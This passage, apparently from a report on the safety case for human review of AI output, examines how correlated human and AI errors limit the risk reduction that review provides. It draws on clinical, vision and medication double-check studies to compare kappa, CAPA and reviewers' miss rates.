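This is the formula that Yang and Park use for human reliability analysis, with kappa in place of the degree of dependence. THERP's low, moderate and high dependence correspond to kappas of 0.05, 0.14 and 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa using a model in which one judge copies the other's result on some cases and answers independently, at the same accuracy, on the rest. Kappa is the share of cases it copies. Cases that are hard for both judges can produce the same kappa without any copying.

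Kappa no longer matches the degree of dependence when the failure rates differ. Take the earlier example of an AI that misses 1% of hazards and a person who misses 20%, including every hazard that the AI misses. The degree of dependence is 1, its maximum, but kappa is 0.08. Klein and colleagues show that a difference in accuracy always limits how high kappa can go, so a low value may only mean that one judge is much more accurate than the other. People making a safety argument should report the four counts, or at least convert kappa into a conditional probability before judging whether it is small.

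### Human–AI values so far

The best-controlled measurements concern pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) distorted photographs in six artificial ways, such as rebuilding them from tiles or covering them with stickers. Nineteen students sorted the distorted images into 16 categories over 11,400 trials, and vision models did the same task. The paper reports human–model kappas ranging from 0.15 to 0.45 in one place and from 0 to 0.4 in another. Geirhos and colleagues found kappas close to zero on two of three sets of altered images in the 2020 experiments, which used older networks.

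Li and colleagues take their values as a sign that people and models still see quite differently, and for a question about vision that is a fair reading. It is less reassuring for a safety argument. If a person and an AI each failed on 5% of cases, a kappa of 0.15 would mean that the person fails on 19% of the AI's failures, and 0.45 would mean 48%. The risk reduction factors would be 5.2 and 2.1. (The average student actually got more than half of these pictures wrong, and kappa might be different on ordinary ones.)

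For language tasks, counts from two studies allow a calculation. The studies are Shi and colleagues' experiment with AI-oversight questions and *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, in which doctors and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 diagnosed 40 cases. The diagnosis study gave each group of doctors a single score per case, counting the case as correct if more than half of the group's diagnoses were correct.

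| Task | Person fails | AI fails | Both fail | Kappa | Person fails when AI fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight questions, unaided raters | 37.5% | 34.7% | 22.0% | 0.39 | 63% |
| Oversight questions, raters who saw the AI's answers | 38.3% | 34.7% | 27.4% | 0.61 | 79% |
| Rare diseases, senior doctors unaided | 42.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0.26 | 100% |
| Rare diseases, senior doctors with AI help | 17.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0.48 | 75% |

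The senior doctors failed on all four of the cases that Claude got wrong, yet their kappa is lower than that of Shi and colleagues' raters, who failed on 63% of the AI's errors. Kappa ranks the two in the wrong order because the doctors' failure rate was so different from Claude's. If the doctors' and Claude's failures were unrelated, all four of Claude's errors would still fall among the doctors' 17 failures about 3% of the time, so the overlap is probably real, but four errors are too few to show how large it is.

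The last row shows a second problem. With Claude's help, the senior doctors failed on seven cases instead of 17, but kappa went up because the help removed nine of their 13 separate failures and only one of the four they shared with Claude. Someone who used the doctors' new overall failure rate of 17.5% to estimate how many of Claude's errors they would catch would be badly wrong.

A larger medical comparison also suggests partial overlap. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller et al., 2025) reports that language models left out the correct diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In what appear to be those same cases, individual physicians named it 30% to 38% of the time. If so, a doctor would supply the missing diagnosis about a third of the time, which makes a second opinion useful but far less reliable than a check must be to receive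 credit for reducing risk.

People and language models also seem to make some of the same reasoning errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), changing a single word in an everyday reasoning question could make both more or less accurate. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, Richardson, Kearns and colleagues gave 383 logic problems to 38 models and checked whether the wrong answers matched fallacies predicted by a theory of human reasoning. More capable models tended to have a larger share of errors that matched. The correlation is modest (0.36), and the study used the theory's predictions in place of actual people's answers, so this is only a hint that better models might err in more human ways. Li and colleagues suspect the opposite for vision, where the best models now equal or beat the best people and seem to do so using different methods.

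### How many cases does a reliable kappa need?

Researchers used to report error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by resampling. They recalculate kappa many times, each time on cases drawn at random from the results, with repeats allowed. With 400 cases, the central 95% of the values spans about 0.2. If a person and an AI each fail on a quarter of cases, a kappa between 0.4 and 0.6 means that the person also fails on 55% to 70% of the cases the AI fails on.

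When Klein and colleagues applied this to an earlier comparison of people with 52 image models, the main finding that people agree with each other more than with models still held. But the data were insufficient to distinguish any model from its neighbours in the ranking, so a team could not have used that ranking to pick the model whose errors overlap least with those of its reviewers.

Klein and colleagues advise collecting at least 1,000 trials per judge and choosing cases on which accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%. Accurate judges make few errors to compare. If one judge makes no errors in the sample, kappa is 0 however many errors the other makes.

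This advice is sound for comparing vision systems, but it is awkward for a safety argument about an AI that errs on 1% of its work. To bring accuracy down to 75%, a team has to select hard cases, and that selection can remove the overlap the team wants to measure. If the person in the earlier example with easy and hard cases now works separately from the AI, the person's failures and the AI's are independent within the hard cases. A test of hard cases alone would therefore give a kappa of 0, although kappa across the full mix of work is 0.15.

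Amoei and colleagues keep the hospital's ordinary cases instead, so their audit needs many more cases. They suggest that a hospital might reject a model if joint errors exceed 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts, and treat the audit as inconclusive if the margin of error includes that limit. At the error rates in their example, a doctor and a model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and 60% of audits with 20,000. As far as they know, nobody has published this four-way count for unaided clinicians and a fixed language model on a hospital's own cases.

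### When both give the same wrong answer

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ, which discards information that is useful for some purposes. For example, someone who compares separate answers from a person and an AI will see a disagreement if the two wrong answers differ, but will see identical wrong answers as confirmation.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure for this called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). A language model can give a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. For each question, CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for the same option and adds up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. If r₁ and r₂ are the average probabilities that the two models put on the right answer, and every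 question has n options, then

chance agreement = r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / (n − 1)

The second term assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. The rest of the calculation is the same as for kappa. A person who picks an option is treated as giving it a probability of 1, so the measure would also work for a human–AI pair.

Suppose a person and an AI each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and are both wrong on 15%. Error consistency is 0.29 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.38 if they choose the same wrong option every time both are wrong, 0.17 if they do so a third of the time, the rate expected by chance, and 0.06 if they never do.

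Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, use a simpler measure. They take only the questions that two models both got wrong and count how often the wrong answers match:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

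One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. The random baseline favors the claim that models are similar, because question writers often include one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others. But when two models both choose that option, they still share a failure.

More accurate models matched more often, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company, architecture and size. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA in 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

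All three results concern pairs of models, so they don't show whether more capable models share more errors with people. Testing this would require giving the same questions to people and to successive generations of models.

Whether the choice of wrong answer matters also depends on the job. The pair in the earlier example each fail on 5% of cases with a kappa of 0.3, so both fail on 1.7%. If they gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, which is the rate for models on Helm, about 1.0% of all cases would pass unnoticed and 0.7% would produce a disagreement that somebody could investigate. A reviewer who only approves or rejects the AI's report produces no second answer to compare, so every error she misses counts the same.

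### Measuring the ratio in actual review

Kappa, CAPA and the matching of wrong answers all describe two judges who work separately. In review, one judge sees the other's answer, and influence in either direction can change the overlap. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases when the model answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

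Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio accounts for this contact because a team can estimate the ratio from reviews done under normal conditions. The team mixes the AI's own errors with planted ones and compares how often reviewers miss each kind. Ghanem also includes matching items without flaws, which would reveal whether a reviewer was catching errors only by rejecting everything.

Ghanem asks for a separate ratio, with a margin of error, for each class of error. These invented results for an AI that writes medical reports illustrate why:

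| Class of error | AI's own errors missed | Planted errors missed | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong dose** | 9 of 150 (6%) | 12 of 150 (8%) | 0.75 (0.3–1.7) |
| **Misread history** | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4.0 (2.3–7.1) |
| **All** | 49 of 200 (24.5%) | 22 of 200 (11%) | 2.2 (1.4–3.5) |

The overall ratio of 2.2 doesn't describe either class of error. Reviewers are good at catching wrong doses, whether a human or the AI made them, but they catch almost none of the AI's misreadings of a patient's history.

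Real data follow this pattern too. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 people and four AI models to tell real photographs of damaged goods and similar evidence from AI-generated fakes. They describe the human and AI errors as largely uncorrelated, but people missed 7% of the fakes from the easiest image generator and 52% from the hardest, and the models missed 2% and 94%. Even if misses were independent within each generator, a person and a model would both miss about 0.2% of fakes from the easiest generator and 48% of those from the hardest, which a forger would obviously choose.

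In medicine, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that five AI systems all gave the wrong first diagnosis in eight of 150 primary-care cases, and that every physician who responded was also wrong in seven of those eight. The overlap isn't surprising, because cases that all five systems get wrong are bound to be hard. But an average over all 150 cases would mostly reflect the other 142, and so would obscure that a second opinion adds almost nothing when all the systems fail.

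A team that has measured what share of the AI's errors its reviewers miss already has the conditional miss probability, and doesn't need the ratio to work out the credit. The ratio is useful later, because the team can easily keep planting errors in the work, whereas confirming the AI's own errors takes experts and time. If the ratio is 4 and reviewers later miss 15% of planted misreadings, the team can estimate that they miss about 60% of the AI's. That estimate assumes that neither the model nor its fine-tuning has changed since the team measured the ratio. Ghanem advises keeping the test items secret and replacing them regularly, since an adversary who knew them could work around them.

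Ghanem's paper has no data of its own. One of the hypotheses it proposes for testing is that reading the AI's verdict first raises a reviewer's ratio.

The hardest part in practice may be finding the AI's errors. Experts have to check which outputs are wrong, and an error that fools both them and the reviewer is never counted. Suppose the AI makes 50 errors and the reviewer misses 20 of them, or 40%. If the experts also overlook the ten most convincing of those 20, the team will record ten misses out of 40 errors. It will report a miss rate of 25% and claim a risk reduction factor of 4 when the true one is 2.5. Planted errors don't have this problem, because whoever planted them knows where they are. The ratio will therefore tend to be too low, especially for the kind of error that people and the AI share.

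## How often do people miss the errors an AI makes?

Experimenters usually know where the AI's errors are, because they planted them or chose cases with known answers. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary care physicians from a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician handled 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that the physician could edit before sending. Four drafts contained errors. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

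If reviewers miss two-thirds of errors, review reduces risk by a factor of only 1.5. That miss rate comes from a simulation, and the physicians might have been more careful with real patients. Four errors are also too few to represent everything such a system gets wrong.

A miss rate is hard to interpret without a false alarm rate, since a reviewer who rejected every draft would miss nothing. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured both. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had moved some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The participants missed 56% of these planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They missed 71% of the two-point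 errors and 45% of the four-point ones.

The instructions warned the experts to verify the AI's scores, and the researchers excluded planted errors that nobody could have checked from the video alone. Both choices probably made the errors easier to catch than in ordinary work. But the experts' own scores agreed only moderately with each other, so some misses may be differences of opinion.

The false alarms matter more when errors are rare. If an AI gets 2% of scores wrong, experts who perform like these will object to about 107 of every 1,000 scores, and nine of those objections will be correct.

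The experts often noticed an error without changing their ratings. They revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error, hardly more than the 17% they revised after seeing a correct AI score. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an expert who has already given a good score has no reason to change it when the AI gives a bad one. The same behaviour would be a failure in Biro's experiment, because the AI's draft goes out unless the physician edits it.

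### Wrong advice about aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. In trials with AI advice, cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9%.

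These percentages are much too low to use as miss rates because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was correct in about half of those trials. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Even those rates count only people who gave up a correct answer. There were two possible answers, so anyone who was already wrong agreed with the AI's wrong advice and also missed its error. In practice rounds, cadets misidentified 23% of the aircraft and the public 48%. If they were equally accurate in the experiment, then when the AI's advice was wrong, about 31% of the cadets' final answers and 66% of the public's would be wrong too. The public's conditional miss probability may therefore be about seven times the 9% that Kahn and colleagues report as automation bias.

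### Wrong diagnoses and faulty code

How often doctors adopt a language model's wrong diagnosis can depend on how the model presents it. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 published cases. Some worked alone and the rest had help from GPT-4, by now an old model. Radiologists adopted its wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time when it gave a single answer or reasoned step by step. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, they adopted a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

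Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of alternatives. But GPT-4 also made different mistakes in the three formats. It got five cases wrong when it gave a single answer, four when it reasoned step by step and seven when it gave the list, so some of the difference between formats may come from the cases.

Thirteen Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice while an assistant built on GPT-4o suggested diagnoses on screen (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*). When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 57% of the time.

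In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each tried to diagnose five rare blood diseases, first alone and then with ten suggestions from OpenAI's o1. When the right diagnosis was not among the ten, the physicians' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and reading the model's reasoning did not help. This result doesn't give a miss rate, because a physician who was right from the start and ignored the list also counts as unchanged.

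For AI-written code, the nearest evidence is Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which student evaluators approved 30% to 48% of a model's faulty programs.

The experiments differ in much more than their results:

| Task | AI outputs that were wrong | Wrong outputs missed or followed | Correct outputs rejected | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients | 22% | 67% missed | – | None |
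| Scores for teaching videos | 28% | 56% missed | 10% | Own earlier scores |
| Aircraft, cadets | About 50% | 8% followed | Unclear | Own first answers |
| Aircraft, public | About 50% | 18% followed | Unclear | Own first answers |
| Radiology, single diagnosis | 25% | 25–31% followed | 10–19% | Separate group |
| Radiology, step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% followed | 6–9% | Separate group |
| Radiology, ranked list | 35% | 63–80% followed | 12–25% | Separate group |
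| Family medicine | 36% | 57% followed | 18% | Separate consultations |

### Why do the rates differ so widely?

Part of the spread comes from what the researchers counted. Biro and colleagues counted errors that the physician failed to correct, while Spitzer and colleagues counted wrong diagnoses that the radiologist adopted. A radiologist who rejects GPT-4's wrong diagnosis and writes down a different wrong one counts as catching the AI's error, but the patient still gets a wrong diagnosis. If people act on the reviewer's answer, the rate at which reviewers adopt wrong advice understates the risk.

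Some outputs are also much easier to verify than others. Kahn's participants could compare three features of an aircraft with a guide, but a doctor may have no quick way to confirm a diagnosis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, cites research finding that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify.

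Whether people answer before seeing the AI's output probably also affects how often they miss its errors. Kahn's participants and Dong's experts gave their own answer first, so they had something to compare the AI's with, while Biro's physicians started from the AI's draft. The lowest rate in the table comes from people who answered first, but none of these experiments randomly varied the order, so the difference could have other causes.

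In all these experiments the AI was wrong at least a fifth of the time, often enough to make an attentive person suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more over-reliance errors when the automation is consistently accurate. The cadets in Kahn and colleagues' own study changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Reviewers of a very reliable AI may therefore miss a larger share of its errors than these experiments suggest, as Stein argued for nuclear regulators.

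However, some AI products in use make errors this often. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion study of three commercial systems that write clinical notes from recorded consultations. The companion study found at least one verified failure in 31% of 565 notes.

### Omissions and visible mistakes

An omission is harder for a reviewer to catch than a visible mistake, such as an invented citation, because nothing in the text points to it. Williams (2026) makes this argument about legal drafting in *From Process to Evidence*. A lawyer can look up every case that a draft cites, but she has to redo the research to discover that it leaves out a controlling precedent. Williams also notes that studies of legal AI have measured how often it fails but not how easily anyone can detect the failures.

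Omissions are common in AI-written clinical notes, making up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The researchers then tested whether AI models could detect omissions. Each model scored a correct note and a copy with one error against the consultation transcript. The models gave the faulty copy a lower score 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing (guessing would achieve 50%).

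People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues report that Biro's physicians caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. This is only mildly reassuring, because the physicians missed most of both and there were only four faulty drafts. A patient's message is also short enough for a doctor to keep in mind everything the reply should cover. Noticing that a note leaves out one detail from a long consultation is probably harder.

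If people do find omissions harder to catch, screening by a second model will remove mostly visible mistakes, so a larger share of the errors left for the reviewer will be ones she tends to miss. Any other earlier check that is worse at catching omissions would have the same effect.

We can learn little about omissions from the experiments on diagnoses and aircraft, because participants saw a specific wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test whether people fail to act when the AI gives no warning.

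### The miss rate and the rise over unaided performance

A safety argument needs only the probability that the reviewer misses an error when the AI has made one, whatever the reason. To find out whether seeing the AI's answer makes her miss more, a team also needs to know how she would do on the same cases without it.

Among these experiments, only Cusacovich and colleagues randomised this comparison and reported it for cases where the AI was wrong. Their assistant ran in all 260 consultations, but doctors saw its suggestions in a randomly chosen 140. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations where it was visible (57%) and 19 of 47 where it was hidden (40%). Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred without seeing the suggestion. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, agreement was 17 percentage points higher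 when the suggestion was visible, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 37, so the experiment doesn't establish that seeing the suggestion had any effect.

A doctor can also make a different error from the AI's. The published totals imply that when the AI was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis was wrong in about 70% of consultations with the AI's suggestion hidden and 88% with it visible. This assumes that a correct first diagnosis always counted as a match when the AI was right. Across all consultations without the AI's help, doctors were wrong 49% of the time. The increase from 49% to 70% comes from the difficulty of the cases the AI gets wrong, and the further increase to 88% comes from seeing its suggestion, plus chance. If the doctor's first diagnosis is final, the safety argument should use the 88% figure.

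Overall, the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three in 75% of consultations with the assistant's help, up from 65% without it.

Another way to estimate the rise is to have the same people answer before and after they see the AI's answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* gives counts from seven clinical studies that did this, from which we can calculate:

| Task | Wrong on all cases, before seeing the AI's answer | Wrong on the AI's errors, before | Wrong on the AI's errors, after |
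|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 24% | 27% | 34% |
| Heart traces | 41% | 67% | 71% |
| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 22% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 27% | 43% | 51% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 23% | 48% | 58% |

The last column gives the raw rate to use in a safety argument where the clinician's answer is final. In six of the seven studies, it is 4 to 10 percentage points higher than the column before it. The exception is the spinal X-ray study, which has only 64 judgements. None of the figures measures how much a second look without the AI would have helped, so seeing the AI's wrong answers may have done more harm than the table suggests.

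Only the studies of spinal X-rays and colorectal lesions used a real AI. In the other five, the researchers simulated one, so the overlap between human and AI errors before people saw the AI's answers partly reflects how its mistakes were simulated. In the colorectal study, before doctors saw any of the AI's answers, they were already twice as likely to be wrong on the cases it got wrong as on cases in general. Seeing the answers raised their error rate on those cases by another 10 percentage points. A study that measured only that increase would have missed most of the dependence between the doctors' errors and the AI's.

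Most experiments report only a raw rate, or only how often people followed the AI's advice. Including an unaided group costs more, and the researchers must also run the AI on that group's cases and report results separately for the cases the AI gets wrong. Spitzer and colleagues had an unaided group but compared it with the other groups on overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues cite a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy below the unaided level. This is evidence that the advice influenced them, but it is not a miss rate.

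For work like Biro's, it isn't clear what "unaided" would mean, because a physician who writes her own reply has no draft in which to miss an error. The natural comparison is the reference miss rate, which a team could measure by giving her drafts written by a colleague that contain similar errors.

Kahn and colleagues did something close to this when they attributed half of the advice to a human analyst. Neither cadets nor the public changed their answers significantly more often for the AI than for the analyst, so calling an adviser an AI seems to make little difference in this task. But the AI and the analyst gave the same kinds of wrong advice, so the comparison can't show whether an AI's natural errors are harder to notice than a person's.

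### When people reject correct advice

People can also trust an AI too little. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials and followed wrong advice in 3.9%. For the public, the figures were 45% and 9%.

The real gap is probably much smaller. The analysis may include trials in which the AI's advice agreed with the participant's first answer, because its number of trials is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice. If so, a participant who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

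The seven clinical studies provide better evidence, because their counts separate agreement from disagreement. When clinicians were wrong at first and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer 19% to 84% of the time, depending on the study. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their correct answer 9% to 36% of the time. Rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake in every study except the one on colorectal lesions.

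The opposite happened when doctors saw the AI's suggestion before committing to a diagnosis. In Spitzer's study, radiologists rejected at most a quarter of GPT-4's correct diagnoses but adopted a quarter to four-fifths of its wrong ones. In Cusacovich's study, family doctors rejected 18% of correct suggestions and matched 57% of wrong ones. People may tend to stick with the first answer they have, whether it is their own or the AI's.

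Distrust can help reviewers catch an AI's errors, but it can also lead them to add new ones. In the knee-scan study, the simulated AI was wrong in 306 of 1,548 judgements. Clinicians corrected 203 of these errors, so their miss rate was 34% and review would seem to reduce risk by a factor of 3. But they also replaced 249 of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, which brought the total to 352 errors, more than the AI would have made alone. Clinicians made the overall result worse in four of the seven studies. A safety argument can therefore base the credit for review on the miss rate alone only if rejected outputs go back for correction or another check. If the reviewer's own answer replaces the output, the calculation must also include the errors the reviewer introduces.

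## Does a second person's check of high-risk medicines prevent errors?

Most of the experiments with AI output took place outside people's everyday work. Hospitals provide evidence about checks in everyday use, because many have had one nurse check another's work for decades. They require this especially for high-alert medicines, such as insulin, opioids and chemotherapy, which can do serious harm after a mistake. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, 72% had a second nurse check the preparation of either all drugs or high-alert ones.

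The argument for a second check multiplies two failure rates, as a safety argument for AI does. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, says such checks can find up to 95% of errors. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* concludes that a second check can cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. Its Canadian counterpart calculated in 2005 that an error rate of 5% would fall to 1 in 400, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019). That is 5% of 5%, which assumes the two people's failures are independent.

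ISMP gives these numbers for independent checks, in which the second nurse reads the order, works out the dose and examines the medicine without knowing what the first nurse concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by holding up a syringe and asking her to confirm that it contains five units of insulin. A reviewer who reads an AI's answer before forming her own view is doing a primed check.

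### Two systematic reviews

Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found 16 articles, most of which reported what staff thought of double-checking. Only one was a randomised trial in a working hospital, conducted on three geriatric wards in Australia. Nurses made 2.98 recorded errors per 1,000 doses when working alone and 2.12 when working in pairs. Adding a second nurse therefore reduced recorded errors by 29%, a risk reduction factor of 1.4.

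If the first nurse takes less care because a colleague will check, the resulting errors lower the check's measured benefit in this kind of trial, but not in a test with planted errors. However, the trial relied partly on voluntary incident reports, which miss most errors, and it covered only tablets, inhalers, creams and similar medicines.

Alsulami and colleagues also describe a Glasgow children's hospital where 130 of 195 reported errors had occurred despite a double check. We can't calculate the miss rate from these figures, because nobody counted the errors that the checks stopped. When the hospital's pharmacy began double-checking everything it dispensed, reported dispensing errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year, but with so few errors, the drop could be due to chance.

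Koyama and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found 13 studies and rated three as good. One, from a Finnish hospital, found significantly fewer errors when two nurses had checked the dose. Another, a simulation, found no significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking procedure. None of the 13 studies measured harm to patients.

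Some of the weaker studies had serious flaws. In a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked through medical records for the errors of nurses who didn't double-check. This difference in method probably favoured double-checking, yet the difference in errors was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

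### What happened on nine wards in Sydney

In a later and much more thorough study at a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They recorded what each nurse gave and how the second nurse, if there was one, carried out the check. A reviewer who didn't know which doses two nurses had checked then compared these observations with the patients' records.

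The hospital required an independent check for most medicines, and its policy included a flow chart of the steps. Nurses nearly always found a second person, but they hardly ever checked independently:

| | Check mandatory | Check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses observed | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Doses that two nurses checked | 3,332 (94%) | 416 (26%) |
| Doses with an independent check | 36 (1.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
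| Errors per 100 doses, with a double check | 72 | 29 |
| Errors per 100 doses, without one | 71 | 37 |
| Odds ratio for an error (95% interval) | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| Odds ratio for a more severe error (95% interval) | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

An odds ratio below 1 means errors were fewer or less severe with the check. The error rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing.

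Where the check was mandatory, it had no detectable effect on the number of errors or their potential severity. The interval is consistent with a reduction of about a third in the odds of an error, but not with one close to 95%. One weakness is that only 231 of these doses went without a complete check, and nurses may have skipped it when they thought the dose was safe. The researchers adjusted for 13 features of the patients, nurses and circumstances, but other differences may have affected the result. Some errors may also have happened after the check, too late for it to catch them.

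Optional checks were associated with fewer errors, mainly fewer wrong doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, so some probably asked because they were unsure. A colleague who knows the nurse is unsure has a reason to check carefully. However, nurses who ask for checks may be more careful generally, which would also lead to fewer errors.

Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 hours a day and cost A$2.7 million a year. The study included only 43 independent checks, too few to tell whether they work.

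### Experiments with planted errors

The simulation that Koyama and colleagues rated as good was a randomised trial by Douglass and colleagues, published in 2018. Forty-three pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient. Some had to give insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check. The others gave midazolam, a sedative that needed only one. The researchers planted two errors, a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight and a vial of the wrong drug:

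| Planted error | Found with a single check | Found with a double check | Odds ratio for finding it (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% | 33% | 5.0 (0.9–27.7) |
| Wrong vial | 54% | 100% | 19.9 (1.0–408.5) |

The 100% appears to rest on a small sample. The published odds ratio and confidence interval fit a comparison of 7 out of 13 with 11 out of 11, and eleven successes in eleven attempts are compatible with a miss rate as high as 24%. Pairs who double-checked still missed the wrong dose 67% of the time, compared with 91% for a single check. If the single-check group shows what the first nurse would have done alone, the second nurse missed about 73% of the dose errors that the first nurse missed. That is a risk reduction factor of 1.4, the same as in the geriatric trial.

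Even this small benefit is uncertain. Nurses may take more care with insulin than with midazolam regardless of policy, and four of the 22 single-check pairs double-checked anyway. Koyama and colleagues report that nurses found both errors more often with independent checks than with primed ones, as the theory predicts, but there were few pairs, and they chose how to check. In some pairs, a more experienced second nurse talked the first out of acting on a correct suspicion.

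Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, explain why the dose was harder to catch. A nurse could find the wrong vial by comparing its label with the prescription. The wrong dose was in the prescription itself, so a nurse could find it only by using her own knowledge of what such a patient should receive. They call this a plausibility review, and suspect that people do it badly in the middle of a mechanical comparison.

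A more recent simulation shows that staff may do little checking even when policy requires it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) had 86 pairs of staff prepare morphine for a fictitious patient. The staff came from a Swiss geriatric department where an independent double check is mandatory for opioids. The researchers planted four errors, such as an expired bottle and a wristband that didn't match the record, and 55% to 63% of the pairs found each one. The median pair performed one of the seven elements of a proper double check. The staff knew they were in a safety exercise and that assessors were watching.

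Pairs of doctors found the patient's recorded allergy more often than pairs of nurses and assistants did (75% against 47%), but noticed the expired drug less often (46% against 69%). A doctor and a nurse might therefore both miss the same error less often than two people with the same job would, but the study included no doctor-nurse pairs.

### Where the 95% comes from

ISMP cites two sources for its figure. Campbell and colleagues (1998) monitored dispensing errors and found that an independent check caught 95% of them. Grasha and colleagues (2001) planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and checkers also caught 95% of those. Pharmacy Times' *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take* (2003) gives a range of 93% to 97% for planted errors of this kind.

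Both results come from pharmacy work. Alsulami and colleagues note that pharmacies often separate the check from the original work in time and place by moving the items to another area. At a bedside, the two nurses usually stand together. Yet *Independent double checks*, a poster from Western Australia's health department, tells staff who check medicines before giving them to patients that such checks can detect up to 95% of errors. The implied 5% miss rate comes from pharmacy work, so it is at best a reference figure for bedside checks.

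The words "up to" matter as well. Apart from the trial by Douglass and colleagues, the studies that ISMP lists give very different answers:

| Errors | Share found | A 10% error rate becomes | Risk reduction factor |
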